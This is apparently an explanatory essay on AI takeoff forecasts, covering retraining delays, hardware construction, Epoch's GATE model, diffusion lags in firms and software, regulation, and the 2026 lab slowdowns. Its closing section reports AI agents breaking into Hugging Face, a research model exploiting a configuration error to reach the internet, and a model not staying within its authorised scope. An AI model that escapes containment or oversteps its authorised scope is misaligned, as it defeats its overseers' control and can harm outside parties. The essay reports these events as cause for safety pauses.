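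Davidson's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Forethought, 2025) estimates the delay, though he described the research note as rough. At the time, a leading model took about three months to train, and one to two years passed between frontier releases. His median guess was that, once AI does all the research, software has to double about five times before the pace of progress doubles. With retraining, it has to double six times, and acceleration takes about 20% longer, because developers use one doubling to halve the training time instead of to make the model more capable.

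This argument can be expressed with the ideas equation. The pace of progress doubles after 1/(λ − β) doublings of A, so five doublings correspond to an exponent of 0.2. If retraining adds one more doubling, the exponent falls to 1/6. Adding one doubling leaves any positive exponent positive, so on these assumptions retraining delays an explosion but doesn't prevent it. The delay is proportionally larger for more extreme forecasts. For example, if one software doubling would have doubled the pace, retraining raises the requirement to two.

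The argument assumes that developers can always halve the training time by using half as much computation. They can do this only if the remaining work still divides efficiently among the same number of chips. If it doesn't, Davidson notes, retraining could slow progress much more. He also assumes that developers finish improving the software before they start training. In reality the two overlap, so his estimate of the delay is too long.

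His spreadsheet simulations gave longer delays because training still takes one to three months when AI suddenly takes over the research. The times below run from full automation of AI research until A becomes infinite.

| Software doublings needed to double the pace | No retraining | First training run takes 30 days | First training run takes 100 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 8 months | 16 months | 27 months |
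| 3 | 5 months | 10 months | 16 months |
| 1.5 | 1.3 months | 3.2 months | 4.6 months |

Davidson concluded that an explosion lasting less than ten months is unlikely unless training times fall first or developers can make large improvements without retraining. Some of the delay in the spreadsheets arises because retraining uses half the compute that would otherwise go to finding better algorithms, rather than from waiting for training to finish.

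The simulations don't answer Ord's objection, since A still becomes infinite. They let developers add computation to the same model continuously, and each improvement in the algorithms takes effect immediately, with no minimum time between one model and the next. The results are useful for estimating when AI might become, say, a thousand times more efficient, but the dates when A becomes infinite depend on leaving out that minimum time.

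Developers can avoid some of the wait by improving prompts, tools and scaffolding, which can make a model better within hours. Forethought's simulations leave out most of these gains. Ord expects them to run out soon if the underlying model stays the same, since they affect only a small part of what makes AI good at research. A forecast for the first few months probably depends more on how far a fixed model can improve in this way than on whether the equation has a singularity.

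### Chip plants, data centres and power

Physical construction has much longer cycles. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips, announced its first plant in Arizona in May 2020 and began volume production there in late 2024. Even in a running plant, making an advanced chip takes around three months. Ord estimates that developing a successor to extreme ultraviolet lithography, the process that prints the smallest features on today's chips, would take decades.

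Data centres are quicker to build than the power supply they need. According to the International Energy Agency's 2025 report *Energy and AI*, a data centre takes two to three years to get into operation, but a transmission line in advanced economies takes four to eight years to build. Waiting times for transformers and cables had doubled in three years. Companies can sometimes move much faster. xAI said it built its first large data centre in Memphis in 122 days in 2024, but it started with an empty factory building, used gas turbines to supplement the grid, and bought chips from a supply chain that had taken decades to develop.

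That supply chain depends on very few companies. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of extreme ultraviolet machines, and it shipped 44 of them in 2024. Three companies, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, make nearly all the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips use. If demand for chips suddenly tripled, TSMC would need more machines from ASML, which would need more parts from its own suppliers. Before expanding, each company would have to decide whether the demand would last. Delays at successive suppliers can add up, and one supplier that doesn't expand can hold back the rest.

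Long construction times don't prevent a software intelligence explosion, which by definition takes place on a fixed stock of chips, but they determine how long hardware stays nearly fixed. If software progress surged for a year and then ran short of compute for experiments, a chip plant ordered at the start of the surge would still be under construction. Further progress would have to wait for capacity that companies had ordered before the surge began.

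The delays matter more for forecasts that rely on the hardware loop, which provides most of the feedback in Davidson and colleagues' network of research sectors. Their simulation of a singularity within six years leaves time to complete about one new chip plant after the acceleration begins. Better chip designs can arrive sooner, because existing plants can make them, and AI could shorten the design work considerably. The hardware loop therefore contains some fairly quick cycles and some very slow ones, but the figure of 5 for its strength does not reflect the difference. The loop could still be strong enough for an explosion, but its full strength might take decades to appear unless AI and robots also made construction much faster.

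### Construction as a cost in GATE

Economists often represent the difficulty of expanding quickly as a cost. *GATE* (2025), Epoch AI's model of AI development, automation and economic growth, uses this approach. In it, an imaginary planner divides the world's output among consumption, computing equipment, other capital, and research on hardware and software, choosing the path that gives people the most valuable consumption over time.

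Research in the model follows the ideas equation, with research spending in place of research labour. Better software improves every chip already in use, whereas better hardware improves only the chips that companies buy afterwards. The model therefore includes some of the hardware delay, since a better design has little effect until companies have bought many new chips.

The starting price of computing is based on Nvidia's H100, which costs about $30,000 and performs 10^15 operations a second, or roughly 10^18 operations a year for each dollar. Large data centres also need cooling, power equipment and fast connections between chips. *GATE* makes each additional unit of computing more expensive when the whole world expands computing at once, to reflect bottlenecks in the semiconductor supply chain. It applies similar adjustment costs to other capital. Chips wear out or become obsolete quickly,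 and physical limits constrain the efficiency of hardware and software and the heat that computing can give off.

Adjustment costs and delays can have quite different effects. Economists commonly assume that the extra cost of expansion rises with the square of its speed. Building the same capacity twice as fast then quadruples the extra cost per year but halves the time, so the total extra cost doubles. A planner who expected enormous benefits from AI would pay that. But if a chip plant takes at least three years to build, no amount of spending can finish it in one. Economists have modeled this kind of delay since at least 1982, when Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott published "Time to Build and Aggregate Fluctuations", and takeoff models could use the same mechanism.

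*GATE* models training as continuous, adding computing to the largest model at every moment instead of in separate runs. Epoch AI argues that this is justified because training budgets grow exponentially, so the most recent additions make up most of the total, and because developers now train models in many overlapping stages. The approximation is reasonable when computing doubles about every six months, but it becomes worse if feedback makes the doubling time shorter than a training stage.

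The model also lets a developer use more computing to run an AI system instead of using more to train it. In one setting that Epoch AI describes, running a system with 100 times as much computing is equivalent to training it with 10 times as much. This offers a limited way around the wait for a new system. Epoch AI cites evidence that most techniques can replace only one or two orders of magnitude of training computing, and the developer still has to obtain the extra computing to run the system.

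*GATE* is a tool for comparing scenarios, and its results depend on the user's settings. Growth in the model can accelerate because higher output funds the computing power that automates more tasks. The standard version gives the planner perfect foresight, which makes construction less of an obstacle than it would be in reality. A planner who knows AI will be valuable in five years can order the factories today, while real companies have to guess and may wait for evidence. An optional setting adds uncertainty about how much computing power automation requires, which Epoch AI expects to reduce investment and slow automation. Another option makes the planner undervalue the benefits of research to others, which also lowers investment.

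Epoch AI acknowledges several other omissions in its model, and they don't all push the forecast in the same direction. The model doesn't account separately for the amount or quality of data, so it could overestimate the speed of progress. It reduces all algorithmic progress to a single number, so it can't represent improvements that work only at large scale. The list of tasks is fixed, although automation might create new ones. Workers who lose their tasks either move smoothly to others or leave work permanently. The model also leaves out all productivity improvements that don't come from AI, so some of its growth forecasts could be too low.

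## From capability to use in firms

An AI system may pass a test of some task years before the economy gets much benefit from it. The system has to become reliable enough for real work, firms have to adopt it, and they may have to reorganise before they benefit. Economists call the delay between a technology being usable and being widely used a diffusion lag. Takeoff models often merge these stages. Davidson's 2023 model, for instance, depends on whether organisations could adopt AI for a task within a year, regardless of whether they would.

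### When a test score becomes a usable system

In *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), a talk he published in his newsletter AI as Normal Technology, Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan describes two ways an AI agent could be 70% accurate. If it succeeds every time on 70% of tasks, a firm can hand those tasks over. If it fails unpredictably 30% of the time on any task, somebody has to check everything it does. He found no benchmark for agents that distinguishes the two cases.

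The value of an unreliable agent depends on how long its work takes to check. Suppose a task takes an employee an hour, checking the agent's attempt takes 15 minutes, and the employee has to redo 30% of the tasks. The employee then spends an average of 33 minutes per task, a saving of 45%. If checking takes 40 minutes, the average is 58 minutes and the agent is barely worth using. Raising the agent's accuracy from 70% to 95% would cut that to 43 minutes, but an agent that nobody had to check would save the whole hour. Use can therefore jump when agents become reliable enough to go unchecked, even if test scores rise smoothly.

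Narayanan's group measured how consistent AI agents are, how well they handle small changes, whether they detect their own failures, and how much damage their failures cause. Across models that three leading companies released over about two years, accuracy rose steeply while reliability rose by only five or ten percentage points.

Programmers, however, describe a sudden change in late 2025. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy wrote that coding agents "basically didn't work before December and basically work since" (quoted in Simon Willison's Weblog, 2026). *November Inflection* (2026) describes small improvements in the models that suddenly made much harder problems manageable. These are impressions from enthusiasts, but they fit the idea of a threshold. If there is one, slow adoption in the past is weak evidence about adoption in the next few years.

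### Electric motors in steam-age factories

"The Dynamo and the Computer" (1990), by the economic historian Paul David, describes the best-known case of slow adoption, the electrification of American factories. American power stations began selling electricity in the early 1880s. In 1899 electric motors still provided less than 5% of the factories' mechanical power, and they took roughly another two decades to reach half.

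A steam-powered factory had one large engine, which turned shafts and belts throughout the building. Many owners replaced the engine with a large electric motor and kept the shafts, which saved fairly little. The large gains came from putting a separate motor on each machine. Firms could then arrange machines in the order of the work, use lighter single-storey buildings, and stop one machine without stopping the rest. But an owner with a sound steam-era building had little reason to abandon it, so the new layout spread largely as firms built new plants. Manufacturing productivity grew much faster in the 1920s, about 40 years after the first power stations.

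Electrification is therefore evidence for a long lag. It is also evidence that a large payoff can arrive without a lasting rise in the growth rate. According to Conversable Economist's summary of Jones, electrification left America's long-run growth rate unchanged.

In "An Exploration of Technology Diffusion" (2010), Diego Comin and Bart Hobijn used data on 15 technologies in 166 countries, going back to the early 19th century. They found that countries adopted a technology on average 45 years after its invention. In their model, new versions of a technology keep arriving, and firms wait until a version is valuable enough to justify the cost of adopting it. A country with higher adoption costs uses older versions, so its adoption curve lags behind the leaders'.

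The 45-year average covers poor countries as well as rich ones, so it overstates the delay in the United States. A forecast of world output, however, has to include the late adopters. Lags also shortened over time, from more than a century for steamships to less than 20 years for personal computers.

Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson describe a different effect in "The Productivity J-Curve" (2021). Suppose a firm's 100 employees make 100 units a year. The firm assigns ten employees to redesign its work around a new technology, and output falls to 90. Statisticians record a 10% fall in productivity because they don't count the new procedures and training as output. When the redesign is finished, all 100 employees work in production again and make 115 units a year. Recorded productivity rises sharply, although part of the gain is a return on unrecorded investment. Measured productivity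 dips and then climbs over time, tracing a J shape.

The three economists estimated that American productivity at the end of 2017 would be 15.9% above the official figure if it included the unmeasured investments that went with computer hardware and software. The J-curve is therefore partly a delay in production and partly an error in measurement. This means weak productivity statistics in the early years are poor evidence against AI, but they don't show that a payoff is coming either, because failed projects also use up staff without raising output.

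### AI as normal technology

In April 2025, Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor applied this history to AI in their essay "AI as Normal Technology". They divide the process into four stages, which Narayanan illustrates with programming in a set of slides also titled *AI as Normal Technology*. First, researchers develop a method, such as a large language model. Companies then build products from it, such as a code editor. Early users try the products, and eventually organisations and laws adapt. Narayanan and Kapoor expect the last stage to take decades.

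The argument doesn't depend on AI progress stalling. AI as Normal Technology said in September 2025 that neither a disappointing new model nor a breakthrough should change how convincing readers find its thesis. It places the limits mostly outside the AI system. For example, Narayanan notes that testing a new medical treatment can require thousands of people and take 10 to 15 years, and no improvement in an AI system's design would remove that step.

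The same guide distinguishes deployment from diffusion. A company can put a new model in front of hundreds of millions of people overnight, but diffusion depends on how many of them use it, for how long and for what. Almost a year after OpenAI added "thinking" models to ChatGPT, which work through a problem before answering, fewer than 1% of users chose them on a given day. Use of thinking models rose dramatically once GPT-5 began selecting the right kind of model automatically. That is less favourable to the thesis, because one product change removed a barrier that had looked like slow human learning.

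Narayanan and Kapoor have narrowed their claims since 2025. In their September guide, they accepted that instant deployment had probably made diffusion slightly faster, and conceded in a footnote that the thesis was more likely to be wrong if AI became able to improve itself. In May, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) stressed that slow diffusion protects jobs but doesn't protect against misuse, since an attacker doesn't have to wait for an organisation to adopt anything. By July, Narayanan was defending the framework as correct "unless and until" some discontinuity occurs, such as recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better successors.

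That condition excludes much of what takeoff models try to forecast. Narayanan argues in the same talk that self-improvement would not automatically produce humanlike AI or put everyone out of work, because AI improves fastest at tasks with checkable results, and creativity is hard to check. But this is a claim about what AI can learn, so the history of factory layouts doesn't support it.

### How many firms use AI

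The best regular data on AI use by American firms come from the Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey, which asks about AI every two weeks. In November 2025, the question changed from covering AI use in "producing goods or services" to covering its use in any business function, so a chart that joins the two series shows a jump partly caused by the new wording (Federal Reserve, 2026).

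On the new question, the share of firms using AI stayed between 17% and 20% from mid-December to early May, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). It averaged just over 21% in the second quarter, according to a Bureau of Economic Analysis paper reported by TechInformed, and reached 22% in July, according to the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis. A rise from 18% to 22% in eight months is about 6 percentage points a year, and at that pace half of firms would use AI by around 2031. At the end of 2025, just over 20% of firms expected to be using AI within six months, which was about right.

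The answer depends heavily on whom the survey counts.

| Measure | Period | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Firms using AI in any business function | Nov 2025 – Jan 2026 | 18% |
| The same, weighted by number of employees | Nov 2025 – Jan 2026 | 32% |
| Very large firms in information, professional services and finance | Nov 2025 – Jan 2026 | 50–60% |
| People using generative AI for work | Nov 2025 | 41% |

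The first three figures come from *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census working paper. The fourth comes from a separate survey of individuals, which Allen (2026) compares with the Census data in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*. Many employees evidently use AI even though their firm hasn't adopted it, and a count of firms gives a small restaurant the same weight as a bank.

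Few of these firms have reorganised. In the Census data, 57% of firms that use AI use it in three or fewer business functions. Two-thirds use it only to help people with tasks rather than replace them, and 2% report that AI reduced employment. McKinsey, a consultancy that sells advice on AI, found in *The state of AI in 2026* that 40% of companies with revenue above $1 billion were scaling up AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier. Only 37% of respondents reported any effect on operating profit, about the same as the year before. The J-curve would produce this pattern, but so would agents that aren't yet reliable enough to save much money.

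### Software development as a test case

Diffusion lags are more likely to be disappearing in software than elsewhere, because the AI tools are good, programmers like new tools, and there are few legal barriers.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a medium-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling pull requests per engineer within a year. A pull request is a batch of code changes that a developer submits for colleagues to review. The company paid for AI tools without limiting their use, so He and colleagues treat the results as an upper bound on what a typical firm could expect.

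The average took ten months to rise from 21.2 pull requests a month to 44.3. To isolate the effect of AI, He and colleagues measured how each developer's output changed after they first used the tools, relative to coworkers whose use didn't change in the same months. Output rose by about 12% at first and kept growing with use. Their main estimate is a 46% gain at the usage levels of April 2026. Two more cautious statistical methods gave about 14% and 18%, neither significant at the usual 5% level, although He and colleagues argue that these methods understate an effect that grows over time. The median pull request nearly doubled in size, so developers weren't just splitting their work into smaller pieces.

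The gains differed between old and new code, much as they once had between old and new factories. Using AI raised output by 44% in codebases the company had started since 2022. In older codebases, the estimated gain was 12%, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero. The newer codebases also used more modern programming tools, so age may not fully explain the difference.

The volume of pull requests tripled while the number of reviewers grew by half, so each reviewer had twice as much to check. Other data suggest that AI-written code also takes more checking. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people needed 11.8% more rounds to review AI-written code. The company responded mainly by automating review. The share of pull requests reviewed by a person fell from 89% to 68%, while the share reviewed by AI rose from 19% to 84%.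 Many of the remaining human reviews were approvals without comment.

This complicates the explanation in *Why AI hasn't replaced software engineers, and won't* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2026). It divides software work into three layers: deciding what to build, executing it, and delivering a product that somebody can answer for. It argues that AI speeds up execution but that the other two layers are hard to speed up. Narayanan estimates that execution is perhaps a third of the work, so doing it instantly would make developers at most 1.5 times as productive. The company's experience fit that limit at first, but within months AI had sped up part of delivery too. The share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise, which is mildly reassuring, but this measure would not detect code that is hard to maintain or has undiscovered security flaws.

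In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) used data on more than 100,000 GitHub developers to measure how much of the extra code from AI tools reaches users. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier, when fewer people had such tools. The table shows developers' activity after adopting all three generations of tools, from autocomplete to agents that work alone, as a multiple of their activity without them.

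| Stage | Multiple |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

Demirer and colleagues attribute the decline to the human steps between writing code and shipping it, which act as weak links. They estimate the elasticity of substitution (σ) between AI output and human effort at 0.25, close to the 0.3 that Jones and Tonetti use for the whole economy. In the four online software stores they studied, more new apps appeared after mid-2025, but total use of apps in the three months after release did not increase. The extra apps may be poor, or users may need time to find them. The data are consistent with both explanations.

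The figure for releases may understate the gain, because a release with three times as many improvements still counts as one. The data also leave out most software that companies write for their own use. A more important uncertainty is whether the gap between code and releases will last. Teams that had used agents for only a few months had barely begun to reorganise, so an estimate of σ from this period mixes permanent bottlenecks with temporary ones.

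AI's effect in software had already grown quickly. Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues (2026) estimated in *Who is using AI to code?* that AI writes 29% of the Python functions of American developers on GitHub. By the end of 2024, AI had raised programmers' productivity by only 3.6%, and all of the gain went to experienced users, according to Utrecht University's *Productivity of AI use in software coding not equal among users*. The later studies use different measures, so the numbers aren't directly comparable, but they suggest that the newer tools have much larger effects.

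### Laboratories as early adopters

Modellers can reply that a takeoff in AI research doesn't depend on restaurants and hospitals adopting AI. A few laboratories do most frontier work, and they can use their own systems before anyone else. Davidson likewise expected a takeoff of about three years for AI's capabilities but about ten for their use. Census figures are therefore weak evidence of how fast AI itself will improve.

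The company that He and colleagues studied is a better guide than factories to how quickly a laboratory would adopt AI. Its experience suggests a lag of months, which is far shorter than the decades that factories took but not immediate. Laboratories may be even quicker, since their staff know the systems better, though how much AI speeds up their research has to be measured separately.

A simple equation shows how much the length of the lag matters. Let f be the fraction of tasks that AI can do reliably, u the fraction firms use it for, and τ the lag in years:

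du/dt = (f − u)/τ

Each year, firms start using AI for roughly 1/τ of the tasks it could do but doesn't yet. If AI can do every task, going from no use to 95% use takes about 3τ. Davidson's ten-year estimate, which starts from 20% use, implies a τ of about 3.6 years if AI could do every task from the start.

The lag also limits the rate at which people's tasks can disappear to 1/τ a year. AI's feedback loops weaken if this rate falls below (1 − σ) times the growth rate of AI labour relative to human labour, so each lag implies a maximum growth rate that the loops can sustain.

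| Lag τ | Years to 95% use | AI labour multiplies each year by at most (σ = 0.3) | The same at σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 3 | 4.2 | 7.4 |
| 2 years | 6 | 2.0 | 2.7 |
| 3.6 years | 11 | 1.5 | 1.7 |
| 13 years | 39 | 1.1 | 1.2 |

If AI labour grows faster than this for long, the feedback weakens. A lag like electrification's would therefore hold growth down for decades, not just postpone an economic explosion. Davidson's shorter lag would still allow very rapid growth. The relevant lag also differs between feedback loops. The software research loop depends on how quickly the laboratories themselves adopt AI, while the loop through general output depends on how quickly everyone else does.

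### Workers who need no new factory

A second reply is that firms could use sufficiently capable AI without most of the reorganisation. In *Situational Awareness* (2024), the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner predicts a "drop-in remote worker", an AI system that joins a company much as a new employee would, with an account, a manager and access to the company's software. He thinks it may arrive while firms are still struggling to integrate weaker systems, in which case AI's economic value would rise abruptly.

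Narayanan answers that factory owners also hoped for a drop-in replacement when they swapped steam engines for electric ones, and were disappointed. The comparison is weaker for a system that could do everything a remote employee does, including asking questions and noticing its own mistakes. Unlike an electric motor, such a system could learn how the company works, so it would fit into the existing organisation as new employees do, without a redesign. The comparison does apply to systems that are very good at some parts of a job and unreliable at others, like the agents in Narayanan's reliability tests.

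Even a perfect AI remote worker would at first only do existing work more cheaply. Managers would still have to decide what to do with thousands of them, and physical work would still need people or robots. Start-ups could build around AI from the beginning, as new factories did around electric motors, but they would need time to win customers from established firms.

### What revenue shows

The third reply is that AI companies are growing unusually fast. Sherwood News reported that OpenAI's finance chief put the company's annualised revenue at $6 billion for 2024 and more than $20 billion for 2025. In August 2026, *The Business Times* put it above $40 billion, and Reuters reported, citing a single source, that Anthropic's annualised revenue had passed $65 billion.

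Revenue is better evidence of use than the number of registered users, because customers rarely keep paying for something they don't use. User numbers are also easy to misread. Narayanan and Kapoor point out in their guide that a popular chart shows ChatGPT reaching 100 million users in two months but stops before growth slowed. A year later, it had only about 200 million. Growth then picked up, and OpenAI claimed 800 million weekly users in October 2025.

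Spending can nevertheless grow much faster than output. At the company He and colleagues studied, monthly spending on one AI coding tool rose about twentyfold between July 2025 and April 2026, from $42 per developer to $856, while pull requests per developer rose 1.7-fold. A supplier's revenue can therefore grow explosively while its customer produces only moderately more code. The two companies' combined revenue is still only about 0.1% of world output. If it tripled every year, it would reach 10% of today's output in just over four years, but the argument about diffusion is about whether it can keep tripling.

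Revenue also matters to forecasts of AI progress because it pays for chips. Technologik's *Musings on Recursive Self-Improvement* quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as saying he can't commit to buying $1 trillion of computing a year in 2027 because the company would go bankrupt if its revenue growth fell even a year behind his expectations. Suppose a laboratory triples its spending on computing each year while its revenue only doubles. After three years, the ratio of computing spending to revenue is 3.4 times what it was at the start, and either investors have to cover the difference or the laboratory has to slow down. Slow adoption by ordinary firms could therefore hold back AI research within a few years, especially in forecasts that rely on ever larger purchases of chips. It would have much less effect on a software explosion that finished within a year using chips the laboratory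 already had.

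## Regulation, politics and deliberate slowdowns

A company can choose how quickly to adopt AI, but it can't skip a required building permit or clinical trial. Many such rules long predate modern AI and apply to any technology. Other restrictions respond to AI itself, as when a laboratory stops a training run after an accident or a governor blocks new data centres.

Parameters fitted to past growth already reflect some of the economic cost of regulations such as building codes and medical licensing, but not reactions to events after the period the data covers.

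### Sectors held back by rules

In 2023 the economist Eli Dourado, in *Heretical thoughts on AI*, asked what would happen if AI changed everything except the economy. He argued that rules and politics hold back four large industries more than technology does. Housing costs in big cities depend mainly on land-use policy. Energy projects such as solar farms, pipelines and transmission lines can face years of permit delays and lawsuits. In transport, supersonic flight over the United States had been illegal for 50 years. In health, the cost of clinical trials had risen from $10,000 per patient to $500,000. The one industry he was sure AI would disrupt was media, which needs no permits but makes up perhaps 2% of world output. By the ceiling formula for weak links, infinitely productive media would add only about 2% to output at σ = 0.5.

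Dourado notes that American productivity grew slowly in the smartphone era, even though digital tools had changed how people work. This history is a weaker guide to AI that could do most jobs itself. Rules can also change for reasons unrelated to AI, as when President Trump ordered aviation regulators in June 2025 to lift the ban on overland supersonic flight.

A commenter on the online forum LessWrong argued under *Heretical thoughts on AI by Eli Dourado* that the chip industry could speed up economic growth by itself, even if the sectors Dourado discusses stagnated. If the industry grew 30% a year, it would become the main driver of faster economic growth around 2040. But new chips need buildings and electricity, so they depend on some of the same permits as those sectors.

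The economist Matt Clancy and Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch AI debated a broader version of the argument in *The Great Inflection?* (June 2023). They discussed AI able to do most or all human tasks, and defined explosive growth as at least ten times the past century's annual rate for a decade or more. Besiroglu gave explosive growth a 65% chance if such AI arrived, while Clancy gave it 10–20%. Clancy worked at Open Philanthropy, which had just published Davidson's takeoff model, so this wasn't simply a dispute between forecasters and outside critics.

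Clancy expects "a billion little bottlenecks". Some are legal, such as planning permission, environmental reviews, and licences for doctors, accountants and plumbers. Others include scarce raw materials, jobs that produce little training data, crops that take a season to grow, and audiences who want human performers. He doesn't think any one of them would prevent explosive growth, but he expects them together to slow the automation of tasks by AI. Industries without such obstacles might improve extremely fast, but their products might then become so cheap that they hardly count in GDP.

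### Drug approval step by step

Dourado and Clancy both use clinical trials in their arguments. The table shows the usual route to approval by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA).

| Stage | Usual length | What AI could speed up | What would still take time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design, laboratory and animal tests | Several years | Finding and designing candidates | Watching for harm in animals |
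| FDA check before human trials | 30 days | Preparing the application | The FDA's review |
| Phase 1, 20–100 people | Several months | Choosing doses | Observing people after each dose |
| Phase 2, up to several hundred patients | Months to 2 years | Choosing and recruiting patients | Waiting for the disease to respond |
| Phase 3, 300–3,000 patients | 1–4 years | Recruitment and analysis | Following patients long enough |
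| FDA review | 8–12 months | Checking the data | The regulator's decision |

The FDA could shorten its own reviews, but trials of drugs for slow diseases would still have to wait for the disease to progress. Besiroglu suggests running more experiments at once. If a trial of a heart drug needs 30,000 patient-years of data, it can follow 10,000 patients for three years or 30,000 patients for one. At $500,000 per patient, the larger trial would cost $15 billion instead of $5 billion, although shorter follow-up should reduce the cost per patient. The one-year trial would also miss any side effect that appears only in the third year. Besiroglu expects AI to help here too, by predicting toxicity and designing more informative trials, but Clancy considers these hopes speculative.

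The COVID-19 vaccines show how far a determined government can shorten the process. Moderna settled on its vaccine's design within days of the virus's genome becoming public in January 2020, and the FDA authorised the vaccine in December. A perfect AI designer would have saved only a few days, because testing and manufacturing took nearly all of the eleven months, even with public money, overlapping trial phases and 30,000 volunteers in the final trial.

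Long trials delay new drugs without necessarily reducing their number. If AI found ten times as many good candidates and trials took seven years, ten times as many drugs would arrive each year after the first seven, provided there were enough patients and clinics. A shortage of patients would be a tighter limit than the length of trials. Drug approval is also outside the loop in which AI improves AI, so slow trials are a reason to expect slower medical progress but not a reason to doubt a software intelligence explosion.

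### Large gains and rival states

Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) reviewed regulation in *Explosive growth from AI automation*, along with other arguments against expecting growth of 30% a year or more. They judged regulation "unlikely" to block such growth, which the magazine Discover translates as a chance of up to one in three. They also thought that shortages of land and energy, slow automation, and difficulty in getting AI to do what people intend were each unlikely to block it, and that research proving harder than expected was very unlikely to. They thought widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century was about as likely as not.

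Several obstacles can together be likely to block explosive growth even if each one is unlikely to do so alone. If five objections each had a 20% chance of blocking it and were independent, the chance that at least one would do so is 67%. If all five succeeded or failed together, the chance would stay at 20%. Erdil and Besiroglu warn against assuming independence, because several objections become stronger or weaker together as σ changes. Clancy's case depends on his many bottlenecks being at least partly independent.

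In the equations, a law that reserves a task for people has the same effect as machines being unable to do it. If laws reserved a quarter of all tasks and all the workers AI displaced moved into them, unlimited AI in the other tasks could raise output 16-fold if the elasticity of substitution between tasks (σ) is 0.5, or eightfold if it is 1/3. An eightfold rise would mean growth of about 30% a year if it took eight years, but about 5% a year if it took forty. Permanent restrictions would therefore rule out endless acceleration but not a temporary surge.

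Erdil and Besiroglu doubt that strict rules would last. AI could raise output by several orders of magnitude, so companies and governments would have strong reasons to remove restrictions or get around them. States would also fear falling behind militarily. Erdil and Besiroglu therefore compare AI regulation to nuclear arms control, which states observe imperfectly, rather than to the rules that held back nuclear power. They add that England banned the export of machinery and the emigration of skilled workers during the Industrial Revolution, but smuggling defeated the bans, and England had repealed them by the 1840s.

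England's experience shows how hard it is to keep a technology from other countries. It is much weaker evidence about restrictions at home, because England never tried to slow its own factories. Nuclear weapons have also spread less than President Kennedy feared in 1963, which makes that comparison less discouraging for regulation. He thought 15 to 25 countries might have them by the 1970s, and nine do today. Restrictions can cause a long delay without covering every country. If the only country that allowed unrestricted AI had 1% of world output and grew by 30% a year, it would need about 18 years to produce as much as the whole world does now.

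Better algorithms make restrictions on training harder to enforce. Erdil and Besiroglu cite an estimate that algorithmic efficiency doubles every nine months, which would cut the computing needed for a given system about a hundredfold in five years. A fixed legal limit on training compute would therefore allow more capable systems every year. The problem may develop more slowly outside the leading laboratories. At the 1.5-fold annual rate that Cunningham and colleagues report for small-scale training, the computing needed would fall only about eightfold in five years.

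Clancy objects that the argument from large gains assumes AI has already become very powerful. If other bottlenecks keep its early benefits modest, politicians will have less reason to change the rules. One permissive country could break this cycle by showing what AI can do, but only if its own economy didn't face the other bottlenecks.

Erdil has since become known for longer forecasts. Epoch AI's *Disagreements on AGI timelines* introduces a discussion in which he and his colleague Matthew Barnett defended very different dates for AI's large economic effects. The *Summary of Epoch's AI timelines podcast* gives 30–35 years or more for Erdil and 10–15 for Barnett, and attributes the gap mainly to their different views of how hard it is to build AI that can act independently. Erdil's longer forecast therefore doesn't imply that he now expects regulation to have a larger effect.

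### When people react to the technology

People change their behaviour during an epidemic, often before any law requires it. In *Fear, Lockdown, and Diversion* (2020), the economists Austan Goolsbee and Chad Syverson used mobile-phone data to study American shopping in the spring of 2020. Visits to businesses fell by 60%, and legal restrictions accounted for only 7 percentage points of that.

A small change to a transmission model can represent such caution. Let x be daily deaths, measured as a multiple of the number at which people would halve their contacts. If each case would otherwise infect 2.5 people,

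R = 2.5/(1 + x)

The epidemic stops growing at x = 1.5, where R equals 1. If deaths fall below that level, people relax and infections rise again. The model can therefore produce a long plateau, or repeated waves if people respond late, instead of one high peak. A model with R fixed at 2.5 would miss these patterns even if it estimated the disease's infectiousness perfectly.

AI could provoke a similar response. Erdil and Besiroglu wrote in 2023 that strict regulation would be more likely if large, visible failures frightened people into action. But a person who stays at home during an epidemic gets much of the benefit, whereas a laboratory that pauses bears the losses itself and shares the added safety with its rivals. Epidemic deaths appear in public statistics, while the public may not learn of an accident inside a laboratory for weeks, if ever.

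### The slowdowns of 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The following month, OpenAI said it had paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which models learn by trial and error, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It kept its largest planned run on hold for longer, restarting it on 28 August, according to its September post *Path to Astra*. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026), Anthropic said it had paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

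In September an OpenAI research model exploited a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. OpenAI stopped training its most capable models and set teams of AI agents to look for other ways out. The agents found previously unknown flaws, and training resumed on 1 October, according to The Straits Times (*OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul*, 2026). The pause lasted 11 days (The Tribune, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*). Reuters also reported in September that OpenAI had dropped its planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*).

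Anthropic went further on 30 November, without an accident prompting it. In an essay quoted in StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), Dario Amodei said the company had delayed pretraining its next model from November to January to improve security and alignment, and could extend the delay if progress disappointed him. Smaller-scale research continued, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026).

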